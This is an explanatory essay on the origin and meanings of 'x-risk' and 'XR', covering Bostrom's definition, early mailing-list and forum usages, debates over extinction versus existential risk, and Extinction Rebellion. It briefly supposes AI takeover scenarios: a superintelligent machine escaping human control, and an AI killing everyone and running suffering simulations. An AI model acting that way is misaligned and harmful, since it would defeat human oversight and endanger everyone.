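# The abbreviations "x-risk" and "XR" for existential risk

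## What does "x-risk" mean, and how did it spread?

"X-risk" is short for "existential risk", a term for dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the full phrase in a paper he circulated in 2001 and published in 2002. By the summer of 2006, transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, had shortened "existential" to an x. The abbreviation later became common on a handful of websites, and journalists occasionally pick it up from people who use it there.

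A few of those places come up often. LessWrong is a group blog and forum, started in 2009, about clear thinking and, largely, artificial intelligence. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and use the most effective ways of helping others, and the EA Forum is its main discussion site. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit from the same movement, advises people on careers that do good. Its name is a rough count of the hours in a working life.

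### What the full phrase covers

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, began by sorting dangers by two measures. "Scope" is the number of people at risk, and "intensity" is how badly the harm would affect each of them. Together they make a grid of six boxes, which he filled with examples:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
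| Personal | Your car is stolen | Death |

Bostrom uses "terminal" to describe not only death but also harms such as a life sentence in prison or a severe and permanent brain injury, which take away for good the life a person hoped to lead. Existential risks are the global version of this. He defines them as risks that threaten either to wipe out all intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

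An engineered virus is an example of the first half of the definition. Bostrom imagined a terrorist or tyrant making one that spreads for a long time before it causes symptoms and then kills nearly everyone it has infected. He thought the worry was realistic partly because researchers in Australia, trying to develop a contraceptive virus for mice, had accidentally produced a mousepox strain that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones.

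Bostrom's example for the second half is a repressive world government that never falls. Humanity could survive under it. A small group might come to power by controlling the first superintelligent machine, build a regime too stable to overthrow, and allow only a small fraction of the good things the future could have held. The example qualifies because the loss is permanent. Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible but would still count as "endurable", since humanity could eventually recover.

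The definition is broader than the word suggests. It would count as an existential disaster if technology stalled and humanity never developed beyond roughly its present condition. A danger can also qualify even if it later turns out to have been imaginary. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have done so, but nobody could be sure of that beforehand, so Bostrom considers the test to have been an existential risk at the time.

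Later definitions also cover both extinction and other losses of long-term potential. Bloom, Pace and colleagues write "existential risk (or x-risk)" in *Existential risk*, a page on the wiki that LessWrong shares with the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. Their examples are human extinction and permanent global totalitarianism. The EA Forum's *Existential risk* page defines the term more briefly, as a threat to "the long-term potential of life", and mentions extinction as one way that potential could be lost.

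### How the short form works

The "x" in "x-risk" stands for the first syllable of "existential", which sounds close to the name of the letter, much as the X in "XL" stands for "extra". The abbreviation shortens the phrase from five syllables to two. Wiktionary's *x-risk* entry calls it an initialism, which is not quite right, since the initials of "existential risk" are ER. To most Americans, ER already means a hospital emergency room.

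Bostrom's *Existential Risks* never uses the abbreviation "x-risk", in any spelling. It does use "existential risk reduction", which LessWrong users later wrote very often as "x-risk reduction". In the journal edition, the top right-hand box of the grid contains only an X, and the text introduces existential risks as the category "marked with an X". This diagram may have helped the letter catch on, but the X only marks a place in the grid, and Bostrom immediately gives the category its full name.

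The spelling has never been standardized. "X-risk" and "x-risk" are the most common forms in the examples below, but some titles capitalize the R, and some writers replace the hyphen with a space or write the term as one word. A user called Arenamontanus used the one-word plural in *Stross on xrisks*, a post on the forum of the science-fiction game Eclipse Phase about some blog posts that the novelist Charles Stross had written in June 2011. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom founded in 2005, also used the one-word form. An annotation in its *existential risk* reading list describes one of his papers as an argument that "xrisk reduction" should dominate the concerns of many consequentialists, philosophers who judge acts by their results. The questions in the *Frequently Asked Questions* on the institute's website, however, use "existential risk" in full.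 This difference seems natural, since newcomers read the questions, while readers of an annotated bibliography probably know the subject already.

The x also stands for "existential" in terms that leave out "risk". The University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory runs its newsletter from a mailing list named "xlab", and "x-safety" appears on the EA Forum as short for existential safety.

### The earliest uses

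Bostrom's phrase "existential risk" became public about a year before his paper appeared in a journal. Bostrom (2001) announced a "presentable version" of the paper on 12 May 2001 to the Extropians, a transhumanist mailing list, after presenting it at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. The announcement uses only the long form. Hardly anyone used the phrase often enough in 2001 to need a shorter one. Bostrom complained in the paper that scholars had written more about the habits of the dung fly than about existential risks, and Bostrom (2009) could still list only three serious books and one major paper, his own, from recent years.

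Five years later the phrase still appeared in full, even in an email subject line, where space is short. On 4 June 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who later founded LessWrong, sent drafts of two book chapters to several mailing lists, including SL4, a list about radical future technology, and the lists of the Extropians and the World Transhumanist Association. The subject line of Yudkowsky's *Two draft papers* (2006) contains the words "AI and existential risk".

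The oldest example of the short form found so far is from a month later. On 5 July 2006 James Hughes, a sociologist and the director of the World Transhumanist Association, sent a newspaper column to the association's list for discussing existential risks, with a subject line that began with "[x-risk]". The message survives in the SL4 archive because Emerson forwarded it there the same day (Emerson, 2006, *Gilbert*).

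The column, by the Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert, is about global warming and does not contain the term. Gilbert argued that people respond to threats that have a face, offend them morally, are imminent or appear suddenly, and that climate change has none of these features. Bostrom had made a similar point in 2002, when he warned that people's fear was probably poorly calibrated for dangers that nobody had yet experienced.

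The square brackets in the message suggest that the abbreviation is older than 5 July 2006, perhaps much older. The list ran on Mailman, which can add a fixed label in brackets to the subject of every message. "[x-risk]" was probably such a label, not something Hughes typed for the occasion. If so, every subscriber would have seen it on every message, and whoever set up the list must have expected them to understand it. The archives of SL4 and the Extropians are large and may well contain an earlier use, so 5 July 2006 is only the latest possible date for the abbreviation's first use.

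Word Spy is a dictionary site that collects new words with dated quotations. Its earliest quotation for *x-risk* is a headline of 8 September 2007, fourteen months after the email. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a transhumanist think tank, used the headline *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007) for the text of a talk that Bostrom had given in 2006. Word Spy's definition mentions only human extinction, so it is narrower than Bostrom's.

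Bostrom opened the talk by giving its title as "Existential Risks and Artificial Intelligence", and he used the full phrase throughout, never the abbreviation. The headline writer shortened both halves of the title, presumably to save room. Bostrom also repeated his 2002 definition word for word, but he had since added a level of scope to the grid for harms that reach future generations. Only terminal harms at that level counted as existential. Ageing was his example of a harm that did not count, because it may kill everyone now alive but later generations could still cure it.

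The two oldest known uses, the 2006 email and the 2007 headline, are not really independent, because they come from two organisations with the same director. In January 2006 Hughes, in *Politics of the WTA*, signed himself as executive director of both the World Transhumanist Association and the IEET. He also edited the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which had published Bostrom's paper, the source of the term. Hughes may have coined the abbreviation, or he may just have run the places where a small group of friends was already using it; the surviving messages fit either explanation.

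### From LessWrong to the press

By 2010 the short form appeared in a web address. On 26 June that year the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, advertised a new group in a blog post, Lifeboat Foundation's *Existential Risk Reduction Career Network* (2010). Members were to take well-paid jobs, give a substantial part of their income to organisations working on existential risk, and help each other with career advice. The post uses the full phrase throughout, but the group's web address was "xrisknetwork".

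LessWrong users saw an advertisement for the same group, and there its promoters made a joke of the abbreviation, offering "X Risk Network" as a name "for those short on time". They still gave the long name first. The people who replied did not bother. In an argument over whether the Lifeboat Foundation did anything useful, they wrote about "x-risk nonprofits" and the prestige of "x-risk reduction", and nobody asked what the words meant. (The Lifeboat Foundation's *X-Risks Network*, in spite of its name, was something else: a plan to map the risks, the arguments about them and the projects against them in a single graph.)

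A post from November 2012 shows "x-risk" partway between slang and ordinary vocabulary. Its author, Luke Muehlhauser, worked at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied the dangers of advanced AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Muehlhauser (2012) used the full phrase in the title, *How can I reduce existential risk from AI?*, and put "x-risk" in quotation marks in the opening paragraph. He dropped the quotation marks one paragraph later and used "AI x-risk", meaning existential risk caused by AI, in the headings and throughout the rest of the text. Both Word Spy and Wiktionary quote from this opening. Muehlhauser also recommended the advisers at 80,000 Hours to readers who wanted to earn money and give it away, so the audiences for the term and for that kind of career advice already overlapped.

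Under the post, a high-school student who was trying to choose a cause listed reasons for health charities and reasons "for X-risk". "X-risk" had come to mean the work of preventing existential risks as well as the risks themselves, so readers would have understood the student to mean reasons for supporting that work, not reasons in favour of catastrophe.

The same shift appears in *X-Risk Roll Call*, a 2013 LessWrong post that collected the educational backgrounds of people in the field to help others decide what to study. In the comments, its author used "x-risk" as the name of the field, wondering why certain lawyers had "ended up in x-risk". People who worked in the field were called "x-riskers". The list included researchers at Bostrom's and Muehlhauser's institutes, as well as staff of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Skoll Global Threats Fund, two organisations whose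 names don't include the word "existential".

Outside this circle, the term first appeared in quotations. Word Spy's example for 2014 comes from an 11 September article on AI by Angela Chen in the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, an American newspaper about universities. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who was giving about $500,000 a year to research on such risks, told Chen that he wanted to push "this X-risk ecosystem forward". Chen's next sentence names two organisations that Tallinn had helped to start, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, but only Tallinn uses the abbreviation in that passage.

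A year later, a journalist was using the term in his own voice. Dylan Matthews attended EA Global, a conference for effective altruists, and wrote about it for the news site Vox on 10 August 2015. He explained the term once, as "existential risks, or X-risks". In the passage that Wiktionary quotes, he then used it without explanation to say that he worried most about pandemics and that almost everyone else at the conference wanted to talk about AI. Jargon often enters journalism this way. The article is weak evidence that the wider public had learned the word, because Matthews used it in describing a particular group of people.

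The abbreviation remains in use. Independent researcher Gwern Branwen's website has an *'x-risk' directory*, an annotated reading list with at least one item from 2025. The list includes items on thermonuclear weapons, the 1918 influenza virus and the chances of complex life evolving, so "x-risk" there still covers roughly the range of subjects Bostrom had in mind, not just AI.

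## Does the "x" stand for "existential" or "extinction"?

The x is short for "existential", but "extinction" begins with the same two letters, and many readers take it for that word. Suppose a forecaster sees a 5% chance that humanity dies out this century and a 3% chance that it survives under a dictatorship that never ends. Both outcomes count under Bostrom's definition, so the forecaster's "x-risk" is 8%, but a reader who thinks the x means "extinction" would put it at 5%. Someone who finds only "x-risk: 5%" in a table can't tell whether the forecaster thinks a permanent dictatorship is impossible or didn't count it.

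Something similar happened to a real estimate, which was first stated in terms of extinction and later in terms of x-risk. In August 2019 AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, interviewed Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student in AI safety at Berkeley. The summary in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* gives a roughly 90% chance that advanced AI will not cause "human extinction by adversarially optimizing against humans", even if longtermists do nothing more to prevent it. (Longtermists think that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.) About five months later Shah described the interview in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, and put the chance that AI "would not cause x-risk" at around 90%.

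Shah's estimate stayed the same, but on the wider reading the remaining 10% has to cover permanent dictatorships as well as extinction. Shah may not have intended any change, and the estimate was too rough for a point or two to matter. The newer wording is also odd because, strictly, an AI causes a risk as soon as it creates a danger, even if nothing bad follows. Shah evidently meant the catastrophe itself.

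Some writers choose the narrow meaning on purpose. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), by Critch and Krueger, concentrates on human extinction despite the "existential" in its title. They thought computer scientists would have more focused discussions about a concrete outcome that nearly everyone wants to avoid. Andrew Critch explained the choice in a podcast that year. According to *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), a blog post about the episode, Critch knew that Bostrom's term was broader and suggested "societal-scale risks" for the other disasters, so that people could work on those without first settling whether each was as bad as extinction. The post adds that even "extinction" is ambiguous, since it is unclear whether humanity would be extinct if everyone had replaced themselves with a digital copy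 of their mind.

By January 2021 Critch had a wider definition. *Andrew Critch on Ai Existential Safety* (2021) quotes him as defining AI existential safety as preventing risks "comparable to or greater than human extinction" in moral significance. The meaning of "existential" in Critch's writing therefore depends on the date. *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a paper that tries to clarify philosophers' terminology, notes that it is not uniform either.

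An EA Forum post, *Existential risk is badly named*, attributes the confusion to the full phrase. "Existential" suggests only a threat to existence, so people naturally take it to mean extinction. The post also gives a moral reason for distinguishing between types of existential risk. Most ethical views favour preventing extinction, but stagnation, in which civilisation survives but stops developing, is a disaster mainly in the eyes of people who think the future should contain as many happy minds as possible. Listeners who reject that view may then discount the whole category. The argument works well for stagnation but less well for a permanent dictatorship, which people of most moral persuasions would want to prevent.

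### Guthmann's formula

On 17 October 2022, Charlie Guthmann posted a short formal argument on the EA Forum about how x-risk reduction relates to longtermism. A commenter, MichaelStJules, suggested distinguishing extinction risk from existential risk. Guthmann agreed, struck out "x-risk" in the main text and wrote "extinction risk" instead. The post is now called *Formalizing Extinction Risk Reduction vs. Longtermism*, and a note at the top reads "I'm not even sure exactly what I meant". The term "x-risk" still appears in two footnotes.

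The argument starts from a formula:

expected value = P(survive) × value if we survive + P(die) × value if we die

Expected value is an average that weights each outcome by its probability. The two probabilities add up to 1, and Guthmann treats risk reduction as raising P(survive). In the model, for simplicity, raising it doesn't change the two values. Preventing extinction therefore does good if survival is worth more than extinction, and harm if it is worth less.

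An example with invented numbers shows how reducing the risk of extinction could do harm. Suppose extinction has a value of 0, and survival means that humanity lives forever under a cruel dictatorship, which has a value of −20. With an 80% chance of survival, the expected value is 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × 0 = −16. If the chance of survival rises to 90%, the expected value falls to −18.

This result does not apply to existential risk. The dictatorship is also an existential catastrophe, so moving probability from extinction to dictatorship leaves the existential risk in the example at 100%. Reducing it would require making a good future possible. If ten of the eighty percentage points moved from the dictatorship to a free society with a value of +20, the expected value would rise from −16 to −12.

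MichaelStJules went further, writing that in a case like this, making extinction more likely would plausibly reduce existential risk. That is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's definition, under which extinction always counts as an existential catastrophe, however bad the alternative. The claim makes sense if "existential risk" measures how much value humanity stands to lose rather than how likely a catastrophe is. But adding up the chances of catastrophe can also mislead. If ten percentage points of extinction risk became nine points of dictatorship and one of freedom, total existential risk would fall by one point, but with the values above, expected value would fall too.

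Guthmann also asked whether the next unit of effort should go into making survival more likely or making the future better. If extinction has a value of zero, the formula reduces to P × V, the chance of survival times its value. The choice then depends on whether P′ × V or P × V′ is larger, where P′ and V′ are the changes in P and V that one more unit of effort would bring. If P is 80% and V is 100, effort that raises P by one percentage point adds 1, while effort that raises V by 2 adds 1.6, so improving the future is the better use.

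The comparison only makes sense if these are two different activities. If the post had kept "x-risk reduction", they would have overlapped, because preventing a permanent dictatorship both reduces existential risk and improves the future survivors would have.

### The search for another letter

Two days later, Guthmann proposed a separate abbreviation for extinction risk in *We Should Give Extinction Risk an Acronym* (2022). Guthmann suspected that people sometimes write "x-risk" when they mean extinction because they want a short term and extinction risk doesn't have one. Guthmann suggested "e-risk", "d-risk" (for death or disappearance) and "a-risk" (for annihilation), but warned that "existential" also begins with e.

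In one reply, Greg Colbourn wrote that "x-risk" should keep meaning extinction risk and that "doom" would be a better word for the wider category. Colbourn then added, "I fell prey to the original confusion," and instead proposed "x-risk" for extinction risk and "ex-risk" for existential risk. Guthmann liked the idea of giving the x to extinction. But both words start with "ex", so readers couldn't tell which one "ex-risk" meant, and the switch would have made sixteen years of earlier writing misleading.

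Matt Sharp objected to abbreviating the term at all. Sharp wrote that abbreviations are useful for long names that come up all the time, but that too often they "needlessly introduce barriers to understanding". That seems right here, since "extinction risk" has only four syllables and most people understand it at once, whereas "a-risk" has two and needs explaining. Guthmann asked whether Sharp would also get rid of "x-risk" and "s-risk", but the thread contains no answer.

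G Gordon Worley III worried that a separate name for one type of existential risk would mostly make it seem more important. Guthmann answered that a clear name can also help people set a subject aside. Worley pointed out that "extinction risk" can mislead too. People call climate change an extinction risk because it could wipe out many species, though plenty of life would remain.

At the end of the month, another forum user tried to replace more of the vocabulary. In *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, Arepo (2022) criticised the existing terms as ambiguous and promised a new hierarchy of concepts.

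### Terms built on the abbreviation

"X-risk reduction" is work that makes existential catastrophes less likely, and some people think the word "reduction" is unnecessary. In the post *The 'far future' is not just the far future*, David Kristoffersson (2020) wanted people to stop describing such work as being about the far future, since the dangers could arrive within the lifetimes of people already born. The wording came up in the comments, where Kristoffersson called "existential risk reduction" "quite a mouthful" and wished for something shorter.

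MichaelStJules, who would correct Guthmann nearly three years later, suggested using just "x-risk", with "reduction" implied, as it is when people say they work on global poverty. In the same comment, MichaelStJules warned that readers might take "x-risk" to mean extinction risk and recommended writing out the full phrase the first time. Kristoffersson accepted "I work with x-risk" but found "the cause of x-risk" clumsy. This may be because "cause" can mean either something people donate to or something that makes a disaster happen, such as an asteroid.

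"X-safety", or existential safety, names the goal instead of the danger. Critch wanted the term because "AI safety" had become vague. Critch said in the 2020 podcast that people who feared extinction had used "AI safety" as a euphemism when it was hard to talk about bad outcomes at all. Some of them ended up claiming that preventing self-driving car crashes was not really AI safety.

Critch and Krueger see a complicated connection between the two kinds of safety. A technique that keeps today's cars on the road might also work on far more powerful systems, but if it doesn't, it could give people false confidence. Problems that engineers usually treat as ethical, such as fairness and accountability, could also become matters of survival once AI affects the whole world.

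In comments on the EA Forum, Critch describes pushing for about five years to replace "(long-term) AI risk" and "(long-term) AI safety" with "AI x-risk" and "AI x-safety". "Long-term" describes when something might happen and can make a danger sound far away, while "existential" describes how bad it would be. For audiences who don't know what the "x" means, Critch recommends "large scale risk".

"S-risk", short for suffering risk, is formed the same way, but its letter causes less confusion. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* gives the usual definition, from 2017, as a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than all the suffering on Earth so far. A newcomer could not infer that scale from the words "suffering risk". In the acronym thread, Guthmann listed factory farming as an s-risk, and Colbourn replied that it would qualify only if it spread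 through space and became permanent.

S-risks overlap with the other categories. The two agreed that a stable totalitarian regime could be both an s-risk and an existential risk, while a permanent collapse of civilisation could be an existential risk without being an s-risk. Guthmann gave the example of an AI that kills everyone and then runs horrible simulations, which would be extinction, an existential risk and an s-risk at once.

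The newest letter is i, for ikigai, a Japanese word for a reason or purpose to live. Soenke Ziesche, an independent researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville use "i-risk" for futures in which people can no longer pursue their ikigai. In *Mapping the potential AI-driven virtual hyper-personalised ikigai universe*, they give the example of writers and designers whose work AI does better and faster. These workers could carry on in their spare time, but might find that frustrating. Ziesche, who coined the term, explained on the Ikigai Podcast that people could survive without suffering and still lack a purpose. The term was still in use in August 2025, in an interview titled *Soenke Ziesche - IkigAI & AI, Ikigai Risk (IRisk)*, where it was written as one word.

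Ziesche and Yampolskiy treat i-risk as a separate category alongside x-risk and s-risk. They correctly expand "x-risk" as "existential risk", but describe it as scenarios in which humans become extinct. This narrow description makes i-risk look more separate from x-risk than it is. Bostrom's definition of existential risk might already cover a permanent and sufficiently drastic loss of humanity's sense of purpose.

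### What "AI risk" is short for

LessWrong users have disagreed about whether "AI risk", without the x, should be read as existential risk from AI. One user thought the phrase was short for "accidental technical AI risk", the danger that well-meaning people build a system that goes wrong. Another wanted it to mean any existential risk caused by AI, including deliberate misuse and disasters that result from mistaken philosophy. This second user's main evidence was the earliest serious use they could find, in which Luke Muehlhauser defined "AI risk" as the risk of extinction caused by AI. The user widened "extinction" to "existential risk", saying that people now tended to think in those terms.

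The first user feared that a broad meaning would turn the phrase into a buzzword, that journalists would use it for Terminator stories, and that machine-learning researchers would stop trusting anyone who worked on the subject. The other side replied that the Terminator is a story about an accident, so a narrow definition wouldn't keep it out. The border between accident and misuse also isn't always clear. For example, an AI might make a persuasive but mistaken moral argument, and people who believed it might order the AI to do something terrible. The first user was mostly persuaded, mainly by the history.

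The question came up again under Shah's newsletter, whose title suggested that "AI risk" might be solved without more help from longtermists. The defender of the broad meaning objected that the optimism applied only to some forms of AI risk. Shah replied that all four researchers in the newsletter, Shah included, seemed to have taken "AI risk" to mean accidental risk, which suggested that most people now did. The defender thought the interviewers' questions might have led the researchers to that reading. Four interviews are weak evidence of how most people now understand the term, but so is the older definition. Shah also doubted that agreeing on definitions would help much, because only about five people were reading the comments and everyone else would keep confusing the terms.

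"AI x-risk" refers to the very worst outcomes but doesn't specify how they would come about. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objected to classifying these risks as either accident or misuse and raised "structural risk" as a further possibility. According to Nielsen (2025), who writes "xrisk" as one word, many people dismiss existential risk from AI altogether because they find it implausible that a superintelligent machine would escape human control. Nielsen thinks this is a mistake, because such a machine would also make it easier for people to create other dangerous technologies.

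## Why is "XR" usually read as Extinction Rebellion?

"XR" is best known as the short name of Extinction Rebellion, a climate movement that began in Britain in 2018, but a few writers have also used it for existential risk. Both phrases shorten naturally to "XR" because "extinction" and "existential" begin with a sound like the name of the letter x, and "rebellion" and "risk" begin with r. The x fits the movement slightly better, since most people pronounce "existential" with a "gz" sound. People who write about existential risk usually shorten it to "x-risk" instead, so the two abbreviations don't often coincide.

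### The movement

Extinction Rebellion grew out of Rising Up!, a small group of British activists whose earlier climate campaigns had mostly failed to attract attention. Carvalho and Gardner, in *Extinction Rebellion*, describe a strategy paper that one of the activists, Roger Hallam, wrote in December 2017. Hallam accepted that the truth about climate change might make most people stop listening, but thought it would frighten between 1 and 5 percent of them into acting. The campaign would ask those people to break the law and, if necessary, go to prison. The group discussed the plan in January 2018 and went ahead despite some misgivings and an argument over the name.

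At the end of October 2018 about a thousand people gathered outside Parliament, heard a "Declaration of Rebellion" and blocked a major road. Police arrested fifteen of them. The following April, protesters occupied parts of central London for two weeks, and police made more than 1,100 arrests. Extinction Rebellion wants governments to tell the truth about the climate, cut net greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2025 and let a citizens' assembly make the key decisions on climate policy. Its best-known method is nonviolent civil disobedience, in which members break the law openly and often accept arrest.

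Extinction Rebellion's founders wanted a brand that would spread easily, and Carvalho and Gardner count more than 1,000 local groups in over 80 countries. Offshoots such as XR Youth kept "XR" in their names. In a YouGov poll of British adults in October 2019, 54% opposed the movement's attempts to shut down London's roads and public transport and 36% supported them, so only about one in ten had no opinion.

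Among software developers, XR is more likely to mean extended reality, which covers virtual reality, augmented reality and mixtures of the two. The phrase is older than Extinction Rebellion and appeared in the title of a 1991 paper. At first it referred to technology that extends the senses, for example by letting people see sound waves.

In August 2026, Wikipedia's list of meanings of XR had 17 entries. They included both of these, as well as X-rays, exchange rates, an iPhone, a range of Honda motorcycles and London's Crossrail project, but not existential risk. Anyone can add an entry, so the omission is only weak evidence that the usage is rare, though the list did include meanings as obscure as a character from a *Buzz Lightyear* cartoon.

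### "XR" as existential risk

The clearest example found so far of XR meaning existential risk dates from 2 June 2021, more than two and a half years after the protest outside Parliament. Jason Crawford, who writes about technological progress, posted *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* on the EA Forum. He asked why the "existential risk (XR)" community disagreed with progress studies, a movement to understand and speed up progress.

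Crawford compared humanity to people in a car on a highway. Both the XR side and the progress side would like to go faster as long as the car doesn't crash. The XR side thinks the car is out of control and wants better steering first, even if that means slowing down. The progress side thinks the car is already losing speed and wants to accelerate.

Crawford used "XR" both for existential risk and for the people who worry about it. He wrote about "XR reduction", but he also asked, "How does XR weigh costs and benefits?" Anyone who saw only that question would probably think it was about Extinction Rebellion, since it is also a reasonable question to ask a group that blocks bridges in protest.

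One reader complained about the wording, in a comment that begins *"EA/XR" is a rather confusing term*. The reader objected that Crawford had lumped effective altruism together with the study of x-risk, but did not object that "XR" already meant something else. Crawford apologised for any imprecision and described the other side as "longtermist EA" people who worry about "x-risk". The title of another forum page about the same disagreement, *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA*, doesn't include "XR" either.

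A second example appeared two months later in *Introducing the Existential Risk Observatory* (Otto, 2021), which presented a new foundation in Amsterdam that hoped to make the public more aware of existential risk. Its Twitter name was "xrobservatory". Twitter allows at most 15 characters in a name, and "xriskobservatory" has 16, which may be why the founders chose the shorter form. On Instagram they used the full phrase. The foundation planned to measure its success by counting articles in major news outlets that contained the words "existential risk", and wanted at least 25% more of them in the Netherlands by the end of March 2022. The short name was an odd choice for that purpose, since a Dutch newspaper reader might well have thought the account monitored climate protests.

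XR also appears in a longer abbreviation. An EA Forum user, apparently writing in 2023, shortened "AI existential risk" to "AIXR" and introduced the abbreviation before using it, which suggests that the user did not expect readers to know it. The same user compared AIXR with "other anthropogenic x-risks", meaning other existential risks that humans create. The longer form avoids the confusion with Extinction Rebellion, although a technology journalist might think it refers to extended reality, the "XR" of virtual and augmented reality headsets.

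Academic papers provide little evidence for "XR" as an abbreviation of existential risk. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) uses "x-risks" and calls the disasters themselves "AI x-catastrophes". At least one recent journal article uses "ER".

XR could also stand for "extinction risk", which Guthmann was trying to shorten in an October 2022 thread. Nobody in the thread suggested XR or mentioned Extinction Rebellion, so the participants may have rejected the abbreviation without saying so or may never have thought of it.

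An EA Forum list of acronyms, compiled with help from staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, contains neither "XR" nor "x-risk". The omission of "XR" is weak evidence that Forum users don't write it, because they write "x-risk" all the time and the list omits that too. Most of the entries are general office and internet shorthand, such as "close of business" and "I am not a lawyer".

None of the examples shows that XR was an established abbreviation for existential risk before Extinction Rebellion used it. No example of that use from before 2018 has turned up, nor has one of any date on LessWrong. The movement's fame may have discouraged people from adopting XR later, but they already had "x-risk", which was at least twelve years old when the protests began.

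Writing for effective altruists also uses XR to mean Extinction Rebellion. *A case for nonviolent protest* (Ozden, 2021), dated 28 November, does so throughout, less than six months after Crawford's post used XR for existential risk. Ozden, who had worked for Extinction Rebellion and a related animal-rights group for two years, estimated that XR had prevented 16 tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions for every pound it spent, which would make it about twelve times as cost-effective as the Clean Air Task Force, a climate charity that effective altruists recommend. The estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 0.4 to 32 times, and Ozden was only 60% confident in it.

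The two subjects have become more closely linked since then. In spring 2023, an EA Forum post suggested that people worried about AI might need civil disobedience too, and pointed to Extinction Rebellion as a movement that had pushed governments to act. The post spelled out the movement's name, but in a discussion like that, "XR" could mean either existential risk or Extinction Rebellion.

### Two uses of "existential"

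Expanding "XR" correctly doesn't remove all the confusion, because the movement and the researchers describe their fears in similar words. Ecohustler's *Extinction Rebellion*, a contributor profile on an environmental website, says the movement aims to "minimise the risk of human extinction and ecological collapse". An x-risk institute could describe its own aim using the first half of that statement.

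Extinction Rebellion is mainly concerned with the breakdown of the climate and ecosystems, and its name refers to the extinction of other species as well as the danger to humans. Its symbol, an hourglass in a circle, is a warning that time is running out for many species. The loss of thousands of species would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense only if it also permanently ruined humanity's prospects.

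In his strategy paper, Hallam also called climate change existential because it threatened elites as well as ordinary people. That alone would not meet Bostrom's definition, since a disaster can affect everyone without being permanent.

Huggel, Bouwer and colleagues (2022), in *The existential risk space of climate change*, compared several uses of "existential". Researchers who study global catastrophes use it much as Bostrom does. In the climate movement, they found, it refers more to the need for fundamental change, as in the slogan "system change not climate change". The wider public often uses it for dangers that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, would rate as high or very high. Politicians also use the word, as when Joe Biden called climate change "the existential crisis of our time" in April 2021.

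The IPCC has rarely used the word "existential". Its fifth assessment, published in 2013 and 2014, did not use it, and none of the "key risks" in that assessment was severe enough to threaten civilisation. A 2022 report did describe sea-level rise as an existential threat to small island states. Huggel and colleagues propose calling a risk existential if it threatens the survival or basic needs of a person, a community, a country or humanity as a whole. The loss of an island state to the sea would qualify under this definition, but under Bostrom's it would be only a terrible local disaster. Someone from the island and someone from an x-risk institute could therefore agree on every fact about the sea level and still disagree about whether the risk is existential.

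### Is climate change an x-risk?

Many people who use the term "x-risk", including many rationalists (the community around LessWrong), think climate change is not one. In Guthmann's thread, G Gordon Worley III wrote that it is "generally not considered an existential risk". Extinction Rebellion's leaders have sounded far more worried. Peace News' *XR*, a critique of the movement's "apocalyptic organising", quotes co-founder Gail Bradbrook as saying that a scientific paper gave a 1 in 20 chance that carbon dioxide already in the atmosphere could cause "existential" warming.

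The main counterargument is that humans are very hard to wipe out. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. John Halstead's 2022 book-length report on climate change and longtermism said that extreme warming had come to look much less likely.

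In a LessWrong discussion of Halstead's work, one user said that anyone could prove within hours that climate change is not an x-risk. The user argued that it would cause extinction only if the climate changed too fast for any population anywhere to adapt, and that humanity would not be extinct even if only ten thousand people survived in a few enclaves. The user admitted that this had been less obvious twenty years earlier, when clean energy was expensive and scientists had not yet shown that runaway warming was unlikely. The user also thought that activists who exaggerate the danger make it harder to talk about real x-risks.

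The example of the ten thousand survivors is a better answer to the question about extinction than to the one about existential risk. If the survivors never rebuilt civilisation, the result would still be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. The user did mention recovery, but gave more reasons to expect survival than recovery.

A second user, who had already spent several hours on the question, was not convinced. This user thought the risk could not be above 1%, because climate models would then show a noticeable chance of outcomes bad enough to cause extinction. But the user would not put the risk below 0.1%, because the models' assumptions might fail in the most extreme cases. Halstead's work seemed to imply a chance of less than 0.001% for runaway warming alone, which the user found hard to justify.

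The first user then conceded that "prove" was too strong, and put the chance that climate change would wipe out humanity at between 0.01% and 0.1%. The user attributed most of that risk to a possible drastic event in the next few decades, such as a sudden release of frozen methane from under the sea, and expected technology to free people from depending on the climate after about a century. Bradbrook's 1 in 20 is at least fifty times this estimate, though the "existential" warming in her figure may not have meant extinction.

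By the end, the two users agreed on nearly everything except what it takes to "be an existential risk". The second thought a 0.01% chance of losing everything was worth worrying about, or would be if the risk from AI were not so much higher. Bostrom's definition can't settle this because it sets no minimum probability. When people say climate change isn't an x-risk, they often mean that the risk is too small to be a priority, which is a different claim and harder to prove.

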